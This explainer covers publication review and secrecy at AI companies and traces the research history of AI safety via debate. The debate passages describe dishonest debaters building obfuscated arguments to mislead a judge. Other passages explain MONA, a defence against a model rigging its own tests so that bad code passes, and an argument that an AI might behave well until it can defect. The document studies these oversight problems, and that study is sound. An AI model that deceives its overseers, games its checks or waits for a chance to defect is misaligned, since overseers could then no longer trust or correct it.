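# Publication Review, Secrecy and Alignment Theory Inside AI Companies

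## What are publication review, staged release and secrecy rules?

Publication review is a company's internal process for approving, changing, delaying or refusing a paper, post or talk by its staff. Companies that build advanced AI systems run such reviews and also have rules on who may use a new model and what employees may tell outsiders. The rules cover both safety and product research, and people who have worked under them disagree about how much safety work the rules have held back.

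Three companies matter most here. OpenAI, announced in December 2015, makes ChatGPT. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with its own research group, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models.

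### Alignment theory and its neighbours

Alignment theory is the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, using definitions, proofs and conceptual argument more than experiments on models. In a standard toy problem, a machine can take an action whose value to its user, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, or propose the action and let the user switch it off. Suppose the user allows the action exactly when U is positive. Acting at once is then worth the average of U, written E[U], and shutting down is worth 0. Deferring to the user is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either, because the user blocks the harmful cases. If U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting yields 2 on average and deferring yields 6. So a machine that has U as its objective, but is uncertain about U, does at least as well by letting the user switch it off.

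Nobody needs a trained model or a data set to check this. What it does need is the right assumptions, and a theorist's next move is usually to attack them. (What if the user makes mistakes?)

Experimental safety work studies how actual models behave. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists among his posts one from November 2025 on "consistency training". This method helped limit sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) in Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which theory alone could not have shown.

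Capability research aims to make systems more powerful. The usual example is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the "T" in ChatGPT. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) calls it pivotal. Google researchers published the paper, and a competitor, OpenAI, built its best-known product on the idea. That gives a company an obvious reason to hesitate before publishing such a paper now, but it is much less clear that the same concern applies to a proof about off switches.

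### A theory paper goes through review

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company extends the off-switch result. She proves that the guarantee fails once the machine can influence what its user wants, but she has no fix. She writes a twelve-page paper and asks for permission to post it.

Outsiders know about the next steps mostly from internal pages that reporters saw and from staff who talked, and no single account covers the whole process. The order below is typical, but the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

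1. Her manager reads the draft and decides whether it is worth the team's time. This is ordinary practice in a corporate laboratory, and the accounts from the three companies say little about it. They do show managers stepping in at the other end, just before publication.
2. A legal reviewer looks for trade secrets. Google is the documented case: eight current and former employees described this as the company's standard check to Reuters, whose story appeared in Business Recorder's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). A theorem contains no code and no training data, so she would probably pass, unless one of her examples described an unreleased system.
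3. Communications and policy staff consider how the paper will look. Google again supplies the documents. According to its internal pages, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before even pursuing certain "sensitive topics", so this review could begin before a draft existed. Three employees dated the policy to June 2020. The list ran to dozens of entries, among them the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Reuters named no entry that amounts to alignment theory.
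4. Someone asks whether the paper would help a competitor. Here the evidence concerns Google DeepMind and rests on a single Financial Times story of April 2025, which other outlets relayed. Papers with information useful to competitors went through a stricter process, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Former researchers also said that the laboratory held back work showing Google's models performing worse, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts.

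OpenAI certainly reviews publications, but the stages of its review are uncertain. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage, who worked on policy research, confirmed that the company has a publication policy and said he had helped write several versions of it. He complained that reviewers examined its outputs "from so many different angles". The evidence about Anthropic is less definite. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, reports that two senior researchers there both described weighing a paper's usefulness against its drawbacks case by case. One of them called staff "generally very free to publish things". These are two people's impressions rather than a documented procedure, and neither researcher was speaking about theory in particular.

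Review of the imaginary paper can now end in one of four ways. The reviewers may approve it as it stands, which may well be the most common outcome. ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reports that, after the disputes of 2020, Google Research executives promised a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and told staff that most papers would need no extra vetting.

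The reviewers may ask for revisions. Reuters saw both the draft and the published version of one Google paper. The draft raised concerns that recommendation systems, the software that chooses what a user sees next, can spread disinformation and feed political polarization. The published version, "What are you optimizing for? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values", states instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. Between the two versions, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges. The authors also removed every reference to Google products. The review probably caused the rewording, though this sequence of events does not prove that for each sentence. Among the Google cases, this one is the closest to alignment in its subject, though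 it is about a product rather than a theorem.

Revision also takes time. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about another Google paper, on language models that reproduce private data from their training text. The researchers eventually removed a discussion of the legal risks.

The company may refuse publication or impose an embargo, a fixed delay between a paper's completion and its permitted release. Google DeepMind reportedly set a six-month embargo for some papers. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former OpenAI policy researcher who said it had become "much harder" to publish policy papers that identify a problem without offering a solution. Much of alignment theory fits that description because it proves that a hoped-for guarantee fails. The same standard would severely affect theorists at OpenAI if reviewers applied it to their work, but the testimony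 does not establish that they did.

### Four kinds of rule

People often use "secrecy" as a single term for at least four kinds of rules at AI companies, and an employee can be bound by one kind but not another.

Publication review can also cover documents written by outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating terms with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Both companies disputed parts of this, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, and that it reserved a right of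 approval only over reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not claim a right to approve the full text. The dispute is about tests of models, so it applies to alignment theory only by analogy.

Rules on model release restrict who can run a system. Staged release means making a model or result available in steps, so that its makers can watch for harm between steps. The best-known early case is OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026, according to Tech Brew, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in phases, starting with a small group of partners, and the US government reportedly approved access customer by customer. A company can hold back a model and publish a paper about it on the same day. The off-switch theorist has no model to hold back, so these rules mostly don't affect her unless the company decides to stage the release of her result.

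A confidentiality duty, the contractual duty not to disclose an employer's non-public information, can be breached in conversation as well as in writing. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company accused them of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' open letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires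 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported. Neither side has made public exactly what the three disclosed, so outsiders can't judge between them. The dispute involved incident investigation and model monitoring; for a theorist, the corresponding question would be whether she may show a half-finished lemma to a friend at a university.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer whether or not it reveals a secret, so it can cover an opinion about facts that everyone already knows. Under such a clause, the theorist could publish her proof and still get into trouble for saying that her employer's products don't satisfy the proof's assumptions. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, posted a clause of this kind from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever". International Business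 Times' *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google then dropped the post-employment part for new hires but did not change existing contracts. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable but feared it would silence colleagues anyway. British law voids any contract term to the extent that it blocks a protected whistleblowing disclosure.

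### Slowed, changed or driven out

"The rules hurt alignment theory" could mean several things, and each calls for different evidence.

The rules slowed theory if the same results reached readers later than they otherwise would have. Researchers could check this by comparing the time between finished draft and company release for theory papers before and after a rule changed. A six-month embargo delays any paper it covers, but showing that it slowed theory would also require evidence that it covered theory papers and that the authors had not already shared the ideas in conversation.

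The rules changed theory if they altered what papers said, or if researchers chose different questions because they expected trouble with the old ones. The best evidence of altered content is a draft that can be compared with its published version, as with the recommender paper. An effect on the choice of questions is harder to show. A shift from proofs to experiments at one company is weak evidence if university researchers, who faced no such review, made the same shift in the same years, because the arrival of capable models to experiment on could explain both. A researcher's own statement that she dropped a topic because of the review would be stronger evidence.

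To show that the rules drove theory out, one would need evidence that theorists left the companies, or gave up theory, because of them. A count of safety researchers who quit is not enough, because it combines people who left for different reasons. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) describes a clear case. Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind after seven years and wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" than when he joined. However, he works on security, and he went on to do the same research at Anthropic. For Brundage, the publishing constraints were one reason among several. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team (its group for the alignment of far more capable future systems), resigned in May 2024 over the company's priorities and a shortage of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had lost confidence that OpenAI would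 behave responsibly. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists both departures, and neither man gave publication review as his reason in it.

### Why refused papers are hard to count

Outsiders cannot count the theory papers that a company's reviewers turn down. They see only the number published, a × W, where W is the number of theory papers the staff write in a year and a is the share that reviewers approve. If the number published falls from ten to five, the reviewers may have become twice as strict, or the staff may have written half as many papers. Even a count of refusals could mislead, because W depends on a: people stop writing papers that they expect reviewers to reject. A very strict review could therefore produce hardly any refusals.

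People who know of refusals may not be free to describe them. Carlini kept the specifics of his complaints private even after he resigned. He also warned that his publication list was misleading, because he had produced those papers only by being willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". A less stubborn colleague with the same ideas would not have published them.

Accounts from inside a single company can also differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI has said that most of its research relevant to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) gets published. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, has said that he met pushback on such work in several projects. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes both, along with Gao's caveat that he may be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Both accounts could be true. Other complaints concern research outside AI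 safety, such as the accusation Gizmodo reported in 2025 that OpenAI had held back economic research that put AI in a bad light.

Plenty of unpublished work was never refused publication. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a team may prefer to spend on the next model, and some results seem too incremental to be worth writing up. The same essay suggests that companies hoard safety research for commercial gain, but it says innocent reasons like these probably explain most of the unpublished work.

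*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* recommends that AI laboratories keep their findings in private, time-stamped repositories. An auditor with access to a repository could compare each draft's date with its release date and see which drafts were never released.

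## Why would alignment theory need open discussion?

When a company withholds a paper, the setback to alignment theory depends on what outsiders would have done with it. The argument that they would have done a lot has three premises.

1. Theorists have no product or benchmark to test their work on. An engineer can train a model and score it on a standard set of problems. Someone who proves that a training scheme would keep a superhuman system honest has no such system to try it on.
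2. Readers find the errors. A proof may contain a false step, or it may be valid but use a definition that leaves out the dangerous case.
3. Later results build on earlier ones, and often different people prove them.

If all this is true, mistakes in a withheld paper go uncorrected, and nobody outside the company builds on it. Research on debate is a good test case. Debate is a proposed way of training AI in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. The research is mostly alignment theory in the strict sense, with some experiments. Much of it came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its public record goes back to 2018.

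### The 2018 game

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all at OpenAI, addresses the problem that people can train a model by rating its answers only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. The paper proposes using a second AI to look for the faults. In a zero-sum game, both AIs see a question, state an answer and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as a matter for experiment.

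To work out which questions such a judge could settle, "AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle only questions that can be solved quickly. If one AI may give H a piece of evidence x, H can settle any question whose evidence is quick to check (the class NP). With two AIs, Alice wins if she can make a statement x such that H(q, x, y) = yes for every reply y that Bob could give. If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, the game covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

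Their prime-counting example shows where this power comes from. Alice claims to know the number of primes below 2^100. Nobody can check 10^30 numbers one by one, so Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half the same way. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge, who has only had to add and subtract so far, tests whether it is prime.

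The proof takes only a few lines because textbooks already describe PSPACE in terms of alternating moves. It assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the authors called the complexity results analogies. In their one experiment, an image classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. So debate had a small benchmark from the beginning, though a score on handwritten digits can't show whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a superhuman system.

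OpenAI's researchers published all of this, along with a website where people could play a version of the game and a long list of reasons to worry, including an unsolved problem about chance. Alice and Bob can settle a dispute over a long simulation by halving it, as they do with the primes, but only if each step is deterministic. If the steps involve randomness, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable. The researchers left this problem open and asked for richer theoretical models.

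### Flaws that neither debater can find

In December 2020, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported bad news from debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. Christiano had also co-written the 2018 paper, and the post doesn't give an employer for either of them. They had repaired several weaknesses in the game. For instance, they introduced cross-examination to deal with debaters who shifted the meaning of their words. The system saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy has no record of how the argument has gone since, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. In theory, this extended the reach of debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that allows exponentially long proofs.

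The researchers who named the problem of obfuscated arguments had no fix for it. In such an argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many steps that both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but the dishonest debater says that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of those statements must be false, but a debater who could say which one for any X could factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. The honest debater can only reply that one of the two must be wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long, correct proof, and the judge has no easy way to tell the two situations apart.

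They also gave a method in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The defender picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, and which one depends on A. Repeating the step for each of them gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false, and a judge who checks one at random will find it about one time in a thousand.

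This removed much of the hope people had for debate in 2018. Barnes and Christiano argued that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a complete proof short enough for someone to write out and for a judge to check, possibly using random choices.

This episode counts against the first premise, or at least a strong version of it, because people tested the theory by running debates and saw the scheme fail. It is awkward for the second premise too. Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, and linked as an example to a Google document that a commenter pointed out was private. So a few insiders had apparently known of the difficulty in principle long before the wider readership heard about it. The 2020 post added the observation that dishonest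 human debaters could often build such arguments in ordinary language.

Once the post was public, anyone could work on the problem. It included example arguments and allowed comments, and Barnes explained the research on the podcast AXRP (2021) a few months later. One commenter suggested that both debaters first write out their whole argument and then quote from each other's text. The reply was that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down, which would limit the method to the complexity class MA rather than PSPACE.

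### Writing out the whole argument

Three years later, Google DeepMind researchers published a theorem similar in form. Nothing indicates that they took it from the comment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) used the 2018 game and the 2020 cross-examination, and added the requirement that the honest debater be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

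Brown-Cohen and colleagues modelled human judgement as an oracle, a box that answers a question in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. Results in complexity theory let a weak verifier check a single powerful prover, but those results fail when the computation contains an oracle. The researchers got round this by making two provers compete.

In their simplest protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes out all T steps of her reasoning. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. The debaters do work proportional to about T log T, while the number of questions humans are asked stays constant as T grows. An obfuscated argument doesn't help Alice here, because Bob can find the bad step by redoing the computation.

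A second protocol dealt with chance, the problem left open in 2018. Before each uncertain step, Alice states a probability. The two debaters then generate a random number together. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. If either debater picks at random, the result is random, so Alice can no longer control it. If Bob thinks her stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge samples human opinion on that step. The number of samples grows with K², where K measures how much the final answer can magnify small errors in the human probabilities. The method saves human effort only while K stays well below the square root of T.

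The authors also published a proof of this second theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every inference. They admitted that they did this mainly to learn Lean, but they told readers to trust the code where its constants differ from the paper's. They thanked a reader, Eric Wieser, for reviewing the code.

The 2023 solution requires Alice to write everything down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post of June 2024, explains why that can be unworkable. An argument that is short in terms an AI can follow may become impossibly long when every step has to make sense to a human. Ideally, the debaters would explore only a small part of the long version by splitting it repeatedly, as in the prime example, but natural designs of that kind bring the obfuscation problem back.

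### Prover-estimator debate, and a wrong theorem

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting claims but changed Bob's job. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were still at Google DeepMind, while Irving did the work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In their protocol, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each one is, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his figure is too high or too low. Only if she has the direction right does she earn a reward, which is proportional to his error. The process repeats for a fixed number of rounds, until a human judges the last claim directly.

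Suppose Alice hides one falsehood among five subclaims without knowing which one is false. Bob gives each a 20% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by 0.2. If she repeats the trick in the next round, he is off by at most 0.04, so she gains almost nothing from the lie. The general theorem is that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, with effort not vastly greater than hers. That effort does contain a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so q is assumed to stay small.

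An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion is wrong never exceeds ρ × ε, where ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong. For example, suppose two thirds of studies support a drug. To overturn that majority, an opponent must discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the opponent picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being discredited, but the majority is always overturned, so ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is much more fragile. If one random step fails each time, every step is 99% reliable but the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 100. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol errs on the side of safety and rejects it.

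The main theorem of the first preprint was wrong. A footnote in the July 2026 version traces the error to the definition of stability, which used the conditional probability of one subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. The footnote credits the last three authors, Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin, with finding and fixing the error. None of them was an author of the 2025 preprint, which *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites with only Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras as authors.

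The best evidence for the second premise in the history of debate is that three university researchers corrected a false theorem that three specialists had released. The evidence would be stronger if the footnote explained how the newcomers got involved, since they may have found the preprint on their own or the original team may have invited them to work on it. The corrected version also came thirteen months after the first, so publication did not bring a quick public correction.

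Readers also found weaknesses that no proof check would catch. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the Alignment Forum, a public site for alignment research. Barnes praised the technical work there but called the paper's title "a bit misleading", since the protocol did not solve the examples in her 2020 post. She expected the title to change, but the July 2026 version keeps it. Irving agreed with her that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscation is for such schemes.

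A pseudonymous commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have the same abilities, as they would if they were copies of one model. He conceded that the paper had not spelled this out, and said this was because the team had worked with the assumption for years. A colleague used to the same assumption would probably not have asked the question.

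On the third premise, later papers show who built on the work. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) keeps the 2023 setting, in which human judgement is a black box, but replaces the two debaters with a single prover. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites work from every stage since 2018. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou at Harvard built what they describe as the first end-to-end test of the prover-estimator protocol with trained language models. A rival company also benefited. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a research agenda on debate, written up with a collaborator at Anthropic, as a fork of the 2018 paper and related ideas.

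### What an embargo does to a chain of results

Suppose four results each take 12 months of work, and each depends on the one before it. With no embargo, the last is published after 4 × 12 = 48 months. Suppose instead that a company holds every paper back for six months. If a different outside group has to prove each result and can't start until the previous one is public, each result takes 12 + 6 = 18 months, and the last is published after 4 × 18 = 72 months. If one team inside the company proves all four, it can keep working during the embargoes, so only the final embargo delays the last result, which is published after 48 + 6 = 54 months.

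The damage depends less on the length of the embargo than on how often the work passes from one group to another. In general, if each of n results is delayed by e months, the public waits n × e extra months in the outside case and e in the in-house case.

A researcher who changes jobs becomes an outsider to the former employer's secret work, because a confidentiality duty usually outlasts the job. Irving co-wrote the debate papers of 2018, 2023 and 2025 and commented on a draft of the 2020 post. That looks a lot like the work of one continuous team, but he did it at three different employers. If OpenAI had kept the 2018 paper secret, he could not simply have built on it at Google DeepMind.

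The real gaps between the four steps were also long. The steps came out in May 2018, December 2020, November 2023 and June 2025, so the gaps were 31, 35 and 19 months. Six-month embargoes on all four would have moved the last step to December 2025 in the in-house case and to June 2027 in the worst outside case. Even a two-year delay is moderate compared with an outright refusal to publish, after which outsiders have to wait until somebody rediscovers the result. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers whose employers allow it hear about each other's work in talks and private drafts before it is published.

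### How many readers does a proof need?

Suppose a proof contains a flaw, and each reader independently has a 5% chance of finding it. The probability that ten readers all miss it is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so at least one finds it about 40% of the time. With sixty readers, the probability that all miss it is 0.95^60, or about 0.05, so at least one finds it about 95% of the time.

Ten is a realistic number of friendly readers for a draft. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which describes how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, thanks eight people by name for comments, including Barnes and Brown-Cohen. On these figures, publication looks like an easy way to raise the chance of success from about half to near certainty.

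The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. People who read the same papers learn to skip the same steps, and everyone tends to assume that somebody else has checked the lemmas. Suppose instead that each reader has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw in one half of all flaws, and that nobody with the usual training ever notices the other half. The average chance per reader is still 5%, but at least one of ten readers now finds a flaw 33% of the time, and at least one of sixty only 50% of the time. Adding more readers with the same background can't raise the chance above 50%.

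Outside alignment theory, *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, showed that a widely cited theorem about a standard learning method is false as people usually repeat it. Many people had read the theorem, but the usual version leaves out a condition without which the learning process can diverge to infinity.

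Checking proofs by computer could leave people much less to read, but they would still have to read the definitions and the final statement, which is where a reader new to the work helps most. If the 2025 team had put its main theorem into Lean, as Irving and his co-authors did with a theorem in 2023, Lean would have rejected the false version. It would not have shown them which definition of stability to use instead, or that Barnes's examples were still unsolved. In *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a 2026 discussion of a Lean proof in another part of alignment theory, one participant reported that AI systems sometimes add assumptions to make a proof easier. Another had read the definitions and the final statement, and was content to leave everything in between to the computer.

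### Would a few good colleagues be enough?

A defender of secrecy can accept most of this and still argue that a company needs only a few excellent readers. If three colleagues each have a 50% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one will find it 87.5% of the time, and matching them would take about forty of the readers in Illustration 2. The history of debate offers some support, since a small group knew about the obfuscation problem years before the public post. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, made a similar bet on a small group in 2018, when it made non-disclosure the default for its new research. The debate papers are also a biased sample, because outsiders would not see an equally successful chain of secret results.

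But the guess that each colleague has an even chance of finding a flaw applies only to flaws that colleagues are good at finding. The same three people wrote the 2023 paper and the false theorem of 2025, and it's hard to think of anyone better qualified to check the theorem. They still missed the error, and they left a central assumption unstated because they were so used to it.

The right colleague may also work somewhere else. Barnes was the obvious person to judge whether a protocol solved her own examples. She mentioned a document she had written during discussions with Irving and others, so her objections did not depend entirely on publication. Defenders of secrecy are therefore about half right about catching errors. A few well-chosen readers can catch most errors, provided that some of them come from outside the team and the company lets them see the proof.

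Choosing readers works much less well for the third premise, because someone has to know in advance who will make good use of a result. A list of trusted reviewers at OpenAI in 2018 might well have included Barnes, but very probably not the two people at Harvard who wanted to train language models on the game, or the team that wanted to remove the second debater.

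## Do the usual reasons for secrecy apply to alignment theory?

AI companies have five common reasons for holding back research. A paper may give away a trade secret, help someone misuse AI, make AI systems more powerful, bring lawsuits or bad publicity, or teach AI systems about the safeguards meant for them. Each reason makes sense for some research, but how well it applies to alignment theory depends on the paper.

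The first is the off-switch theorem, along with the imaginary researcher's proof that its guarantee fails once a machine can influence what its user wants. The second is a conceptual post, without proofs, which argues that a capable AI system might behave well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly.

The third is a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It is experimental work rather than theory, so it serves as a comparison. Google DeepMind published it, and Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety, explained it to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) MONA is meant to stop a model from learning to cheat in several steps. For example, a model that has to write a program and its tests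 might first write tests that almost anything passes, then a bad program that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the final result and passes credit back to the earlier steps, so the model can learn to write easy tests. Under MONA, an overseer scores the tests when the model writes them, based on how useful they look for the task, and later success never changes that score.

Easy tests might lead to a final reward of 10 and rigorous ones to only 6, because the model often fails the rigorous ones. Ordinary training then favours easy tests. If the overseer gives rigorous tests 8 and easy ones 3, MONA favours the rigorous ones, even if the overseer never suspected a trick. The drawback is that the model also has no incentive to make a brilliant move that the overseer doesn't understand.

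### Trade secrets

A trade secret is worth money because competitors don't have it, and it is hard to see how a competitor would use the off-switch theorem. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team can use outside research that offers a solution or a way of measuring something, but is unlikely to use work that only improves understanding of a phenomenon, unless it concerns a core problem. He was advising outsiders and did not discuss what Google DeepMind should publish. Still, if a large company's safety team gets little immediate use out of most theory, a rival's product team probably gets less.

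The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that chose secrecy in 2018, agreed that its own theory had little practical value. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) says that machine-learning researchers had no use for logical induction, one of MIRI's best-known results. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

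If a conceptual post takes an example from an unreleased model, the author can usually cut the example and keep the argument. With a training method such as MONA, the secret may be the main content. A competitor would like to know which models a company trained with it, how the overseers chose their scores and how many hours of human work it took. Shah said, though he was fairly uncertain, that companies might reasonably give high priority to keeping progress on algorithms secret, but Google DeepMind did publish MONA.

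The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code and science worried him more, because it could make the race between developers so close that none could adopt a safety method that caused delay without falling behind. An alignment theorem is both science and a contribution to safety, so these categories alone don't determine whether to publish it. But his concern about racing gives little reason to keep a proof about off switches secret, since the proof would hardly help a rival catch up.

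### Misuse

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes several kinds. The hazard can come from data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or from an idea without technical details, such as making a bomb from nuclear fission. Drawing attention to a public fact can also be hazardous, because people with bad intentions may have overlooked it.

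Alignment theory contains very little hazardous data, unlike some other safety research. Google DeepMind tests whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Shah considers much of the information in those tests hazardous. He also suspects that many outside evaluators have weaker information security than Google. A reviewer who is used to such material has good reason to be strict, but a proof about off-switches contains nothing comparable.

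It is harder to decide whether ideas should be kept secret. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends largely on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can use it. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because the manufacturer can send a patch to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that their field works the same way.

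The proof that the off-switch guarantee can fail does badly on one of these tests, since its author has no repair to offer. But if no product relies on the guarantee, attackers have nothing to attack, and the readers who benefit are those who were about to rely on it. That would change if a company built the scheme into a product. Research on jailbreaks, which belongs to security rather than theory, shows how much timing can matter. Shah recalled that Google DeepMind once made no attempt to stop jailbreaks, because its models couldn't do enough damage for misuse to be a serious worry. Its models might now be able to do that much damage, and the company does try to stop jailbreaks. The same jailbreak paper could have become much more hazardous in that time.

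MONA is easier to misuse than either piece of theory. A method that makes a model do what its trainer wants also works for a trainer with bad aims. But that trainer would need the equipment and staff to train a powerful model, which rules out most attackers.

### Capability spillover

For theorists, the most serious of the five reasons for secrecy is capability spillover, the use of safety research to make AI systems more powerful. MIRI explained it with two analogies.

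In interval arithmetic, a computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. For example, the square root of a number between 2 and 3 lies between 1.41 and 1.74, rounded outwards. The rules take careful thought to work out and protect the user from hidden rounding errors, but they don't make any computation faster. If alignment theory resembles interval arithmetic in this way, theorists should spread it as widely as they can.

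Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though it isn't enough on its own to sort photographs of cats. An engineer can now build a program that sorts them without thinking much about probability. If alignment theory is similar, a theorem could help someone build a more powerful system ten years later, in a way no reviewer could have predicted.

The off-switch theorem looks much more like interval arithmetic. It describes when a machine should defer to its user, and deferring doesn't make a machine cleverer. The same goes for the essay about a system that bides its time. An essay on what optimisation fundamentally is would be a harder case, and MIRI was doing roughly that kind of research.

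MONA's possible spillover is much easier to foresee. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell which of a model's many actions earned the final reward, whereas MONA scores each action separately. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he guessed the method improves current models' overall capability, though it needs far more human input. He said that he was speculating and that the MONA paper had not examined the question.

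For theory, the worry is mostly about the distant future, and MIRI conceded that it matters less if advanced AI is close, because an abstract insight would not have time to change how people build such systems. Google DeepMind's published safety plan treats AGI by 2030 as plausible, according to Shah's interviewer, Rob Wiblin. A company that takes that date seriously has less reason to withhold theory because of its long-run effects on capability, though it has just as much reason to withhold a training method.

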